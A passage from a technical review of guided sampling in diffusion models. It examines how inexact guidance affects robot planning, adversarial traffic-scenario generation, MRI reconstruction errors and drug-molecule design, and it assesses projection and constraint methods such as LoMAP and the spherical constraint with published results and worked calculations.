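Policies can also produce bad movements without guidance. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a robot that draws five candidate movements and picks the one that best fits a planned path, partly to filter out the erratic or physically invalid movements that the unguided policy sometimes produces. The robot chooses 15 times a second, or 54,000 times an hour. If one choice in 10,000 were dangerous, it would make about five dangerous choices an hour.

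### Generating traffic for safety tests

Near-crashes are rare in recorded traffic, so developers generate them to test driving software. According to *LD-Scene* (2025), some earlier generators guided vehicles with formal rules such as avoiding collisions, while others used objectives designed to create danger. The guide in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) combines speed, drivable area and collisions. It steers toward a collision only when the two cars are within a set range, so that the other driver isn't aggressive all the time.

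An off-manifold scene might contain a car that leaves the road or brakes in a way no driver would. If the driving software being tested then has a collision, developers may learn nothing from it about how well the software drives. Adjusting the software to avoid such collisions could make it worse in ordinary traffic.

Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) measured both protective and adversarial guidance in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*. Their realism distance compares the accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) of generated vehicles with those of real ones, and lower is better.

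Protective guidance penalises collisions and leaving the road. With five denoising steps, it reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 4.83 to 4.02 percent and the share that left the road from 3.27 to 2.46 percent. The realism distance rose from 0.46 to 0.51. This rise could be chance, because the unguided distance had a standard deviation of 0.11 across random seeds. With 25 steps, guidance again reduced both kinds of failure, but the realism distance rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

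The guided plans lost realism even though they could not leave a flat subspace. Phoolari and colleagues compress each vehicle's planned accelerations and turns linearly into 32 numbers, and the guidance changes only those numbers. A model of vehicle motion then converts the plan into a path. The guidance can still move plans to parts of the subspace where real driving is rare.

For the adversarial test, Phoolari and colleagues increased the weight on pursuing the tested car together with the size of each guidance step. They used 100 scenes and three random seeds.

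| Pursuit weight | Step size | Collisions with tested car (%) | Adversary off the road (%) | Realism distance | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 33.6 | 3.9 | 0.58 | 6.1 |
| 60 | 0.10 | 47.8 | 5.8 | 0.66 | 7.8 |

Stronger guidance doubled the rate at which adversaries left the road, but collisions rose even faster. If each scene has one adversary, at most 15 percent of collisions at the weakest setting and 12 percent at the strongest could involve an adversary that left the road. On that assumption, most collisions pass a simple test of validity, which is that the adversary stayed on the road. The table doesn't include results without guidance, so it doesn't show how often adversaries would have left the road without it.

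The realism distance pools all vehicles and time steps, so it can stay small even when an adversary behaves badly. If one vehicle in 20 is an adversary and the others drive as before, the adversary's accelerations must shift by at least 2.6 on this scale to raise the pooled distance by 0.13, the increase in the table.

Even exact guidance would probably raise the realism distance, because real crashes involve harder braking and steering than ordinary traffic. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) gives this explanation for its high realism distance. Comparing the samples with recorded near-crashes would be more useful, though these recordings are scarce.

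Guidance can increase collisions in simulated traffic without sending more cars off the road. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) used a guide with terms for both realism and danger. Adding guidance produced the highest collision rate of the three settings compared and slightly reduced off-road rates.

Inexact guidance has a further cost if developers want to estimate how often an event happens on real roads. With exact guidance, they could correct for the extra danger by giving each generated scene a weight of exp(−J):

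P(event) = E[exp(−J) · 1_event] / E[exp(−J)]

Here 1_event is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and both averages are over guided scenes. Approximate guidance produces scenes from some other distribution, usually unknown, so these weights give the wrong answer. The collision rate of 47.8 percent can help compare two versions of the software, but it can't be converted into a crash risk this way.

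### Reconstructing medical images

A complete MRI scan can take hours, so scanners usually record only part of the data and software fills in the rest. DPS-type methods guide sampling using the mismatch between the generated image and the recorded data. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two types of reconstruction error. Type-I errors are visible artifacts, such as structures that aren't anatomical, while Type-II errors look plausible but are false for the patient being scanned.

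A radiologist may recognise a Type-I error and order another scan. Type-II errors are more dangerous because nothing in the image looks wrong. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday et al., 2026) shows two examples from neural networks that don't use diffusion guidance. One reconstruction added a groove to the surface of a brain, and the other removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

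Exact guidance can't prevent Type-II errors. Suppose 2 percent of patients have a lesion that doesn't affect the recorded data. An exact posterior sampler then shows the lesion in 2 percent of its reconstructions, whether or not the patient has it. So it misses 98 percent of the real lesions and adds a false one for 2 percent of healthy patients. Every image is realistic and fits the data, but 3.9 percent of them are wrong about the lesion.

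Software that always left the lesion out would be wrong for only 2 percent of patients. Gupta and colleagues note that posterior sampling has at most twice the smallest achievable error, and its error in the lesion example is close to that limit. Its advantage is that repeated runs reveal the uncertainty, since about 2 reconstructions in 100 would show the lesion. DPS may lose this advantage when the data are consistent with several possibilities, because its bias can make one of them appear in nearly every run.

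*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tests how details disappear from brain scans by pasting details from one scan into another, in combinations that barely change the simulated MRI data. The reconstruction network, a U-Net without diffusion, produced nearly the same image with and without the pasted detail, so it would have lost a real detail of this kind. One pasted mass noticeably changed the data, so comparing the reconstruction with the recorded data could detect its loss, but no check of realism could, because the image without the mass also shows a normal brain.

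*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) describes a tool that flags suspicious patches in restored scans. The developers reviewed the flagged patches in four MRI test images with a medical officer. The paper cautions that such tools generally look for false structures relevant to a particular task and don't find every error.

The clearest measurements of plausible-looking errors from DPS come from photographs of faces. Jin and colleagues compared standard DPS with a version that uses the diffusion network differently but keeps the formula for the measurement correction. In the inpainting task, a quarter of each face was missing. For each task, three readers compared the two reconstructions of 1,000 faces, first without seeing the original photograph and then with it. The table shows how many faces had a majority preference for each version; the rest were ties.

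| Task | FID, DPS | FID, modified | Preferred without original, modified / DPS | Preferred with original, modified / DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 45.4 | 50.4 | 68 / 6 | 102 / 10 |
| Gaussian blur | 33.5 | 36.6 | 7 / 6 | 25 / 4 |
| Motion blur | 35.9 | 39.1 | 2 / 4 | 23 / 5 |

For the blurred faces, about 97 percent of the comparisons were ties even when readers could see the original. But seeing the original raised the number of faces with a clear preference from 19 to 57 out of 2,000, as expected if some of the errors were plausible. Standard DPS had the better FID in all three tasks, while readers who saw the originals usually favoured the modified version when they had a preference. Standard DPS therefore seems to have been less faithful to individual people, although its results were more realistic overall. On blurred ImageNet photographs, however, readers who saw the originals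 preferred the modified version only 8 times to 3, which could easily be chance.

Jin and colleagues argue that false details can enter through the diffusion model's own update, before the measurement correction. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the modified version also changes the denoised estimate that DPS uses to compute its gradient. The comparison also measured preferences between face images instead of counting hallucinations in medical scans, so the results don't provide an error rate for patients.

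Diffusion may also help reduce such errors. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) combines a direct prediction with a diffusion model for scans from low-field MRI machines.

### Designing drug molecules

Diffusion models can help design drugs by generating the atoms of a small molecule and their positions inside the pocket of a target protein. The guide may be a docking score (an estimate of how strongly the molecule binds), a measure of drug-likeness or an estimate of how easy the molecule is to make. An off-manifold molecule has impossible bond lengths or angles, overlapping atoms or high strain energy. It may still get a good docking score in that shape, but the real compound would take a different shape and might not bind, so chemists could waste months making and testing it.

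*PocketVE* (Zhang and Bi, 2026) reports results for an earlier model, TAGMol, with and without gradient guidance. Guidance improved the median docking score from −6.08 to −7.77, where lower is better, and raised the share of molecules without atomic clashes from 78 to 93 percent. But it also reduced the share with valid three-dimensional geometry from 65.6 to 58.6 percent and increased strain energy from 401 to 457.

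This comparison is better evidence of harm from guidance than the maze tests were, because it includes an unguided control, but it doesn't show that the inexactness caused the harm. Only 75 percent of the real reference molecules passed the geometry test, so exact guidance could also lower the pass rate by favouring real molecules that fail it.

Zhang and Bi's own model uses classifier-free guidance to steer generation towards good docking, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They varied only the guidance scale and generated 100 molecules for each of 100 protein pockets.

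| Guidance scale | Median docking score | Valid geometry (%) | Strain energy | Free of clashes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.70 | 78.6 | 164.9 | 90.6 |
| 1 | −7.20 | 78.0 | 127.4 | 90.7 |
| 3 | −7.56 | 81.1 | 127.7 | 93.6 |
| 5 | −7.89 | 80.6 | 127.9 | 94.0 |
| 10 | −8.12 | 78.5 | 137.7 | 95.0 |
| 15 | −8.00 | 75.1 | 160.4 | 94.9 |
| 20 | −7.61 | 72.0 | 187.5 | 94.5 |

Guidance scales up to 10 improved the docking score with almost no loss of validity. The small rise in validity at scales around 3 to 5 may be due to chance. Beyond 10, validity fell, and the docking score that guidance was meant to improve also worsened.

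Pass rate is also a poor measure of how natural the molecules are. At a scale of 5, the generated molecules passed more often than the real ones, but their strain energy was about twice as high (127.9 against 65.3). Zhang and Bi also found that the distances between atoms moved steadily further from those in real molecules as the scale increased.

The number of sampling steps affected validity more than moderate guidance did. With 25 steps, validity was between 64 and 67 percent at guidance scales of 0, 1, 5 and 10. With 200 steps, it was between 80.2 and 80.4 percent at all four scales, so guidance in this range did no measurable harm to validity once the steps were small enough. The sweep in the table used 100 steps, so smaller steps might also recover some of the validity lost at a scale of 20.

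Developers can miss the damage guidance does if they tune its strength on the wrong measures. *Prior-Guided Flow Matching for Target-Aware Molecule Design with Learnable Atom Number* (2025) tests a model called PAFlow at guidance strengths from 0 to 400. As strength increased, predicted binding improved but drug-likeness tended to fall, and the developers chose 350 by weighing binding against other molecular properties. In Zhang and Bi's later comparison, PAFlow had the best docking scores of all the models, but only 47.4 percent of its molecules had valid geometry. Its strain energy was 1,835, or 28 times that of the real molecules. Without the same measurements for unguided PAFlow, it is unclear how much of this came from guidance.

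Guidance doesn't always reduce validity. *MacroGuide* (2026) guides molecules towards forming large rings. In its unconditional setting, validity stayed between 98.9 and 99.5 percent at all five strengths tested. Removing the square from one of the guide's terms had a larger effect than changing the guidance strength, reducing validity to 92.4 percent. In the conditional setting, validity ranged from 87.6 to 93.3 percent, depending on strength.

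### Why realistic samples can be unsafe

Similarity to the training data is only a partial guide to whether a sample is safe, because safety depends on the surroundings, the patient or the protein. A sample can be safe without resembling that data. Du and Song steered a real robot into a behaviour that was new for its policy, and *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that genuine steering has to go beyond the movements a policy has learned. Even a realistic sample can be unsafe, as when a robot arm reaches for a cup exactly as in the demonstrations and hits a hand that wasn't there during training.

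The guide's own score can't show that a sample is safe either, even if the sampler never follows the score's gradient. Searching more samples makes it more likely that the sampler will choose a bad one with a high score. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. A sampler that picks the highest-scoring of five will choose a bad one about 0.5 percent of the time, and one that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 will do so 63 percent of the time.

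Tests on images show why a second measure is necessary. In *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), raising the target reward with eight-step previews made images match their prompts less well on all three benchmarks, according to an independent measure. Results with shorter previews were mixed. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) also evaluates steered images with reward models not used for steering. A physical simulation or a comparison with the true image is stronger evidence where one is available.

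Measuring the rate of rare failures also takes far more testing than measuring average quality. If 100 independent scenes produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A robot that makes 15 choices a second reaches 30,000 in 33 minutes, but choices made moments apart in the same room are not independent trials.

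## Projecting or constraining guided samples

A sampler with an inexact guide can still produce plausible samples if something else limits where the guide can move them. The methods in this section try to remove the part of the guidance error that moves samples off the data manifold, without making the guide itself more accurate. They can't correct an overshoot along the manifold or the uneven split between clusters that DPS produced in the two-cluster test. Calculations without a named source follow from each method's published formulas.

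### Projecting the gradient with an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder D turns the code back into an image. He, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, use one to filter the gradient of a loss L defined on clean images. At each sampling step they compute the denoised estimate m and move it:

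m ← m − c_t ∇L(D(E(m)))

Here c_t is a step size, and the gradient is with respect to m. The method then takes an ordinary DDIM step with the altered estimate. Unlike DPS, it doesn't differentiate through the diffusion network, which saves time and memory. But when the data manifold is flat, the network's derivative removes the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, so without it the autoencoder has to remove that part.

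By the chain rule, the gradient passes through the derivatives of the decoder D and the encoder E. He and colleagues prove that, for a perfect autoencoder, the resulting gradient lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. If the manifold is also flat and the denoiser is exact, the noisy samples stay concentrated on their shells.

A "perfect" autoencoder in this sense must do more than reproduce every data point. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with encoder E(x, y) = x + y and decoder D(z) = (z, 0). This autoencoder reproduces every data point, yet the gradient of the loss L(D(E(x, y))) points 45 degrees away from the axis, because the encoder's output depends equally on x and y. He et al. exclude this case by assuming that the encoder and decoder are pseudo-inverses of each other. Training on clean images doesn't enforce this, because clean images don't vary in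 directions normal to the manifold. Early in sampling, the denoised estimate is also a blurry average, unlike the images an autoencoder is normally trained on.

A second version encodes m, moves the code down the gradient and decodes the result. The new estimate is always an output of the decoder, so it can follow a curved manifold. It is guaranteed to be realistic only if every code decodes to a realistic image, which He and colleagues also assume. They use the same assumption to argue that guiding a latent diffusion model preserves the manifold automatically. But if the assumption held, random codes would decode to realistic images, and no diffusion model would be needed to find realistic codes.

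The test used the method to generate 1,000 faces meant to resemble reference photographs, with 50 sampling steps each. Kernel inception distance (KID), like FID, compares sets of images, and lower values are better. FreeDoM is a training-free method of the DPS type.

| Method | KID | Face mismatch | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.0442 | 1.391 | 3.4 |
| FreeDoM | 0.0452 | 0.569 | 10.7 |
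| Gradient at m, no autoencoder | 0.0473 | 0.516 | 5.8 |
| Gradient through autoencoder | 0.0467 | 0.531 | 7.8 |
| Gradient on the code | 0.0445 | 0.579 | 6.9 |

Skipping the diffusion network's derivative saves time, but running the autoencoder uses up some of that saving. Projecting the gradient barely improved realism. Moving the autoencoder's code brought KID almost back to the unguided level, but the face match was slightly worse than FreeDoM's. Face mismatch is also the loss that guided the samples, so a low value is weak evidence of a real likeness. He and colleagues report a large gain in realism from projection in a super-resolution test, so the benefit of projection depends on the task.

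The autoencoder also limits where the method applies. Lee and Choi point out that planners usually have no pretrained autoencoder for their data. Separately, Yang and colleagues object to the assumption that the manifold is flat.

### Fixing the length of each step

The spherical constraint of Yang and colleagues needs no model of the manifold. An unguided step moves to the predicted mean μ(x_t) plus noise of standard deviation σ_t in each coordinate. That noise has length close to √d σ_t, so nearly every possible next sample lies on a thin sphere around μ(x_t). The method picks the point on this sphere where a linear approximation to the loss is lowest:

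x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) − √d σ_t ∇L/‖∇L‖

The gradient is the same as in DPS, so the extra computation is negligible. The update contains no randomness, however, which makes the results less varied. Yang and colleagues therefore mix the guided direction u = −∇L/‖∇L‖ with ordinary noise,

v = (1−λ) σ_t ε + λ √d σ_t u

and rescale v to length √d σ_t before adding it to the mean. They recommend a mixing weight λ between 0.05 and 0.2.

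The sphere restricts the length of the step but not its direction, so it allows an adversarial gradient as easily as a good one. If the gradient concerned a single value in a colour image, the pure update would change that value by 443σ_t and still land exactly on the sphere, whereas Gaussian noise would never change one value that much. Even with λ = 0.1, the guided part is 49σ_t long.

A point on this sphere also may not lie on the noisy shell around the data. If the data manifold is flat and the denoiser is exact, the DPS gradient runs along the manifold, so the guided part of the step does not change the sample's distance from it. Rescaling reduces the random noise that should keep the sample at the right distance. With λ = 0.2 at every step, samples end up 3 percent too close to the scaled manifold. For a colour image, this is about 19 standard deviations inside the shell, compared with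 about 4 for λ = 0.1. With λ = 1 on Ho and colleagues' schedule, a sample at α_t = 0.5 would be at less than 1 percent of the correct distance from the scaled manifold.

The method worked well in tests despite this, so trained networks can apparently tolerate some missing noise. The table shows results on 1,000 face photographs, with about 92 percent of the pixels hidden in the inpainting task. Lower is better for both measures.

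| Task | FID, DPS | FID, constrained | LPIPS, DPS | LPIPS, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 21.2 | 15.8 | 0.212 | 0.115 |
| Super-resolution | 39.4 | 30.3 | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Deblurring | 44.1 | 28.2 | 0.257 | 0.208 |

The earlier manifold constraint of Chung and colleagues did worse than plain DPS on all three tasks, with FIDs of 39.2, 144.5 and 95.0. A method designed to keep samples on the manifold can still produce poor images when the measurements are noisy.

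The advantage of the spherical constraint grew when Yang and colleagues used fewer steps. When they cut inpainting from 100 steps to 20, the error of DPS rose from 0.233 to 0.590, even with a retuned step size, while the error of the constrained version rose from 0.132 to 0.267. At 20 steps, the constrained results for super-resolution match those for deblurring on all three measures, which is probably a copying error. They also made the DPS step 100 times larger and projected each result onto the sphere, and the pictures showed no artifacts. This is good evidence that limiting the step's length helps, because the guide was the same.

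The constraint doesn't make the guidance more exact. Exact guidance moves the mean in proportion to σ_t² and the size of the guidance gradient, whereas the spherical update moves it in proportion to σ_t, regardless of the gradient's size. Using four times as many steps halves σ_t at each step, so the total shift doubles. At 1,000 steps, Yang and colleagues guide only every fifth or twentieth step, to save time and keep more variety. They acknowledge that they can't fully avoid losing variety, and they don't measure the loss separately.

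### Projecting plans onto nearby training data

Planners usually have access to the recorded plans they learned from. Lee and Choi use these plans in local manifold approximation and projection (LoMAP), which needs no further training. After each guided step, LoMAP takes the noisy plan x and does the following:

1. Compute the denoised estimate of x.
2. Find the 5, 10 or 20 training plans most similar to it.
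3. Add independent noise to each of these plans, at the noise level of x.
4. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the r directions that account for 99 percent of the variance among the noisy plans, and store them as the columns of a matrix U.
5. Replace x with UUᵀx, which keeps only the part of x along those directions.

The planner then resets the first state to the observed one and continues. Searching all the training plans at every step would be slow, so Lee and Choi cluster them beforehand and search only the nearest few clusters.

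Similarity here means cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths, so plans to wait at (0.2, 0.2) and at (0.8, 0.8) count as identical. Lee and Choi acknowledge that this measure may work poorly for very high-dimensional states such as camera images.

The formula in step 5 also depends on how the PCA handles the mean. Standard PCA subtracts the mean of the neighbours. If the neighbours cluster around (5, 5) and differ only along the direction (1, −1), then U contains only that direction, and UUᵀx sends the point (5, 5) to the origin. The projection makes sense only if the PCA skips this subtraction, or if the code subtracts the mean from x before projecting and adds it back afterwards, but the paper doesn't specify either.

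A more basic weakness is that a combination of feasible plans can be infeasible. In the earlier example of two routes around an obstacle, the infeasible route through the middle is exactly their average. If LoMAP retrieves both valid routes and the PCA keeps their directions, the projection leaves the infeasible route unchanged.

### What the projection does to the noise

A noisy plan should contain noise in all d dimensions, and that noise should have a norm of about √(d(1−α_t)). Projecting the plan onto r dimensions reduces the norm of the noise to about √(r(1−α_t)). A HalfCheetah plan has 736 dimensions, and 20 neighbours span at most 20. At α_t = 0.5, projection therefore reduces the norm from about 19.2 to at most about 3.2.

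So the projection can itself take a sample off its noisy shell. This gets worse as U more closely matches the directions of a flat manifold, because a perfect match removes all the noise perpendicular to the manifold and puts the sample on the scaled manifold instead of the shell around it. Lee and Choi describe the operation as a projection onto the tangent space of the noisy manifold. But the noisy manifold is the shell, which has d−1 dimensions, so a true tangent projection would remove one direction, while this one removes more than 700.

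Noise can also spoil the estimate of U. When neighboring training plans differ by much less than the noise added to them, PCA mostly finds random directions. This noise is independent of the noise in x, so these directions have no particular connection to the current sample.

Both problems shrink late in sampling. At α_t = 0.99, the noise in the HalfCheetah plan has a length of only about 2.7 before projection and 0.4 after it. Lee and Choi restrict the projection to middle and late steps, which they found took less computation and sometimes worked better, but they give other reasons for this. They suggest that early denoised estimates are biased toward common features of the data, and that the learned reverse steps are least accurate in the middle of sampling. They don't discuss the lost noise or add any back.

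If the data manifold is flat and the score is exact, a lack of noise normal to the manifold does no harm, because the denoised estimate is the same at any distance from the manifold. But a trained network has seen few inputs with so little noise for the stated noise level, so its behaviour on them is uncertain. The good results below suggest that the damage is small or outweighed by the benefits, but this could easily be tested with a version of LoMAP that restores the noise.

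*ManifoldGD* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by projecting only the guidance, leaving the score and the random noise unchanged. The method generates small synthetic datasets for training image classifiers. Its guidance pulls each noisy sample x_t towards a typical example c of its class, with a force proportional to c − x_t. It estimates the local tangent space from noisy neighbours of c, much as LoMAP does, then removes the part of the pull normal to that space.

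Without the filter, the pull would denoise the sample a second time, because the vector c − x_t contains all the noise in x_t with its sign reversed. Roy and colleagues report better FID and classification accuracy than earlier training-free methods.

They also warn that strict tangent projection can smooth the results too much and limit exploration, and they propose subtracting the normal component instead for finer control. As printed, though, the two operations are the same, because subtracting a vector's normal component leaves its tangent component and the formula has no weight to make the correction partial.

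### How much LoMAP improves plans

In the largest maze, Lee and Choi compared LoMAP with Diffuser and with other ways of steering Diffuser. One repeats each denoising step several times, as in the robot tests by Wang and colleagues. Another uses a separately trained policy to choose subgoals, and the diffusion model fills in the route between them. The table gives the artifact ratio, which is the share of start–goal pairs with at least one wall crossing.

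| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Repeated denoising | Learned subgoals | LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

LoMAP had the lowest ratio in every row, but more than a third of the pairs still produced an infeasible plan. Its ratio hardly rose as the number of plans grew, so its failures are concentrated on particular pairs even more than plain Diffuser's.

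This makes the gain for a single plan hard to judge. The model fitted to Diffuser's ratios assumes that some pairs are safe and the rest share one failure rate, and under it 8.8 percent of Diffuser's plans cross a wall. When the same model is fitted to LoMAP's ratios at 10 and 30 plans, 38 percent of pairs are unsafe and 22 percent of the plans for those pairs fail, which gives an overall failure rate of 8.5 percent. The fit is rough, since it predicts a ratio of 0.38 at 20 plans. LoMAP's overall rate could be as low as 4.2 percent if all pairs were equally risky, or far higher than 8.5 percent if the unsafe pairs nearly always fail. LoMAP clearly makes more pairs safe, but a count of the plans that cross a wall would be needed to tell whether it makes the average plan much safer.

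Lee and Choi also report that LoMAP raises a realism score in all three mazes, for instance from 1.36 to 1.47 in the largest. The score measures closeness to training plans, and LoMAP is designed to move samples towards them, so the increase is expected and is little evidence of whether plans pass through walls.

Comparison with the simulator provides better evidence. The average squared error between the planned next state and the simulated one fell for all nine combinations of robot and dataset. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it fell from 0.352 to 0.285. The largest reduction was for Walker2d on medium-replay data, from 0.829 to 0.506, and the smallest was for Hopper, also on medium-replay data, from 0.049 to 0.045.

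Lower errors came with a higher average score over the nine running and hopping tasks, 82.8 compared with 77.5, although the 77.5 comes from Janner and colleagues' paper and not from a new run. About 40 percent of the total gain comes from Hopper on medium data, where the score rose from 74.3 to 93.7. On the other eight tasks, LoMAP averages 81.5, barely more than restoration-gap guidance and the trajectory aggregation tree, another method for refining plans, which both average about 81.1.

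The improvement is by far the largest on AntMaze. Lee and Choi applied LoMAP to the subgoals of Hierarchical Diffuser and measured success rates over 150 runs.

| Maze and data | Hierarchical Diffuser (%) | With LoMAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 42.0 | 92.7 |
| Large, play | 54.7 | 74.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 78.7 | 98.0 |
| Large, diverse | 46.0 | 82.0 |
| Average | 55.3 | 86.7 |

The paper gives standard errors of 5.3 to 7.3 points for the results with LoMAP. The standard error for 150 independent successes or failures can't exceed 4.1 points, so these figures must describe something else. The average gain of 31 points is still too large to be chance. The gain also makes sense because the simulated robots in the training data walked around the walls, so a series of subgoals built from their recorded routes is less likely to jump across a wall.

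Plain Diffuser also improved, from 13.3 to 34.2 percent, but remained far behind the hierarchical planner without LoMAP. Breaking up a long plan therefore helped more than projecting it. Lee and Choi don't compare LoMAP with a planner that copies the most similar training plan, so it is unclear how much the diffusion model still contributes when its samples are projected. The results also don't show that LoMAP corrects guidance errors in particular, since it reduced wall crossings even in mazes where no reward guide was used.

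### Weakening guidance along the score

Classifier-free guidance has no external guide to filter, but its push can still have a component normal to the noisy shell. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* starts from the observation that the score without the prompt points roughly in that normal direction. Let n be the unit vector along this score and Δs the difference between the scores with and without the prompt. Jia and colleagues choose the push that best follows Δs while paying a penalty for movement, and they make movement along n ten times as costly as movement in any other direction. The solution is

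guidance = β (Δs − 0.9 (n·Δs) n)

where β sets the strength. Nine tenths of the component along the score disappears and everything else stays. The correction needs only an inner product and a subtraction, and sampling took about 1 percent longer.

Jia and colleagues call this Riemannian steepest descent. It measures the size of a step with a metric that depends on the step's direction as well as its length. The method is guaranteed to give the best descent for a given metric, but the user has to choose the metric, and nothing guarantees that the choice matches the data.

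For flat data, the choice is partly right, because the score points straight across the shell and the formula correctly treats that as a single direction. But a 5-dimensional manifold in a 100-dimensional space has 95 normal directions, and the formula weakens the push in only one of them, leaving any wrong push in the other 94 unchanged.

An automatic version sets β so that the guidance and the score incur the same penalty. The score-based penalty is heavier for movement along the score, so if it were used alone, a push at right angles to the score would be √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the score. This would hold even where the prompt no longer affects the image and Δs is mostly network error. The version Jia and colleagues tested adds a second penalty based on the network's internal features, which changes that factor. For data near a manifold, the score gets longer as the noise disappears,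 although Jia and colleagues say that the strength falls naturally during sampling because the score gets shorter.

An experiment on SD-XL with 3,000 images tested the drawbacks of moving along the score. A higher CLIP score means a better match to the prompt.

| Relative cost along the score | FID | CLIP | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 26.20 | 33.70 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 25.85 | 34.30 | 0.20 |
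| 10 | 25.75 | 34.35 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 25.80 | 34.15 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 26.50 | 32.10 | 0.18 |

The correction clearly reduces garish colours but improves FID only slightly. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop at a cost of 50 to over-constraint, which is puzzling given the formula. A cost of 20 leaves 5 percent of the component along the score and a cost of 50 leaves 2 percent, so the two updates are nearly the same. An older method, APG, removes the component completely, which they say is equivalent to an infinite cost. Yet in their main comparison on SD-XL, APG matched prompts slightly better than ordinary guidance, at 33.78 against 33.62. Something other than the amount removed probably caused the drop at 50.

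Choosing a better guidance scale gives part of the same improvement. In the same set of tests, ordinary guidance had an FID of 26.29 at a scale of 15 and 25.90 at 7.5, while the automatic version reached 25.10. In a blind study, 37 participants preferred the automatic version to ordinary guidance in 52.5 to 70.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the image model and the quality being rated. They liked its colours and realism most. These results support using the method to make better pictures, but none of them measures distance from a manifold.

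### The cost of staying close to old data

A sampler that has to stay near existing data may miss a good solution that the data doesn't include. Lee and Choi concede this but say they aim for reliable plans in settings where failure is dangerous. They suggest combining LoMAP with methods that enlarge the dataset, for example by joining pieces of recorded plans.

Exact guidance has the same limit, because its target gives zero probability to any plan that has zero probability under the data distribution. An objection to this limit therefore applies to the target as much as to the projection. But LoMAP is stricter than exact guidance. If it is applied at the final step, when no noise remains, the finished plan is a linear combination of at most 20 training plans, apart from the states that the planner resets.

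Projection onto neighbouring training routes cannot produce Diffuser's V-shaped routes, each made from two straight training routes. If all the training routes are straight and run at constant speed, every weighted sum of them is also straight, so no choice of neighbours can give a V. For example, suppose one training route runs from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), another runs from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and a plan follows the first to the centre and then the second. Projection onto the two routes turns the plan into their average, a straight line along the horizontal axis that starts and ends in the wrong places. Adding joined routes to the dataset, as Lee and Choi propose, would fix this, but someone would have to produce them first.

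Their experiment with guidance towards rarely visited regions only partly answers the objection. In the pictures, Diffuser with LoMAP finds feasible shortcuts that Diffuser alone misses, which suggests that LoMAP can preserve rare behaviour. The experiment doesn't test behaviour absent from the data, and they leave to future work benchmarks that require recombining the data into new behaviour.

Old data may also contain bad behaviour. LoMAP picks neighbours by similarity and ignores their reward, so it can pull a promising plan towards mediocre ones. The benchmark results show little sign of this. Scores rose for all three robots on the medium-replay data, which include everything the agent did while it was still learning, and on AntMaze, where many recorded routes never reach the goal. In these tests, making plans executable evidently mattered more than any pull towards poor examples.

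The benchmarks don't test changes in the environment, because the robots face the same mazes and physics as in the recorded data. If someone locks a door after the data were collected, the dataset still contains routes through it. Projecting a plan onto those routes would move it toward the locked door, and could cancel the effect of a guide that was steering the robot around it.

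## Reducing the guidance error or avoiding its gradient

Projection limits where an inexact guide can push a sample but does not reduce the guide's error. Other methods bring the guidance closer to the exact term through better training or better estimates during sampling. A sampler can also draw many samples and use the reward to weight them or choose among them, which reduces or eliminates the effect of gradient errors. Calculations without a named source follow from the definitions and examples already given.

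### Training a guide on comparisons

Lu and colleagues designed contrastive energy prediction (CEP) so that a perfectly trained guide gives exact guidance. Each training batch contains K clean samples, all noised to the same level. A network f gives every noisy sample a number, and training minimises

loss = −E Σ_i exp J(x_0^i) · log( exp f(x_t^i) / Σ_j exp f(x_t^j) )

where i and j run over the batch. The fraction is the share of the batch's total that the network assigns to sample i. Many clean samples could lie behind x_t^i, so on average the factor exp J(x_0^i) becomes E[exp J | x_t^i]. The loss is then a cross-entropy between two sets of shares, and it is lowest when they match:

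exp f(x_t^i) / exp f(x_t^j) = E[exp J | x_t^i] / E[exp J | x_t^j]

This must hold for every pair, so f equals log E[exp J | x_t] plus a constant, which disappears in the gradient. This result requires unlimited data, for the averages to be exact, and a network flexible enough to match every batch at once.

Lu and colleagues divide each exp J by its sum over the batch to limit the instability that exponential weights cause in training. They acknowledge that this biases the result and that larger batches reduce the bias.

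The bias can be large when success is rare. With the earlier all-or-nothing reward of 10, if every noisy sample in a batch of 100 has a success probability h of about 1 in 1,000, exact guidance is about 957 ∇h. The normalised loss gives about 95 ∇h, a tenth of the correct strength, because most batches contain no success. A squared-error guide would be weaker still, at 10 ∇h.

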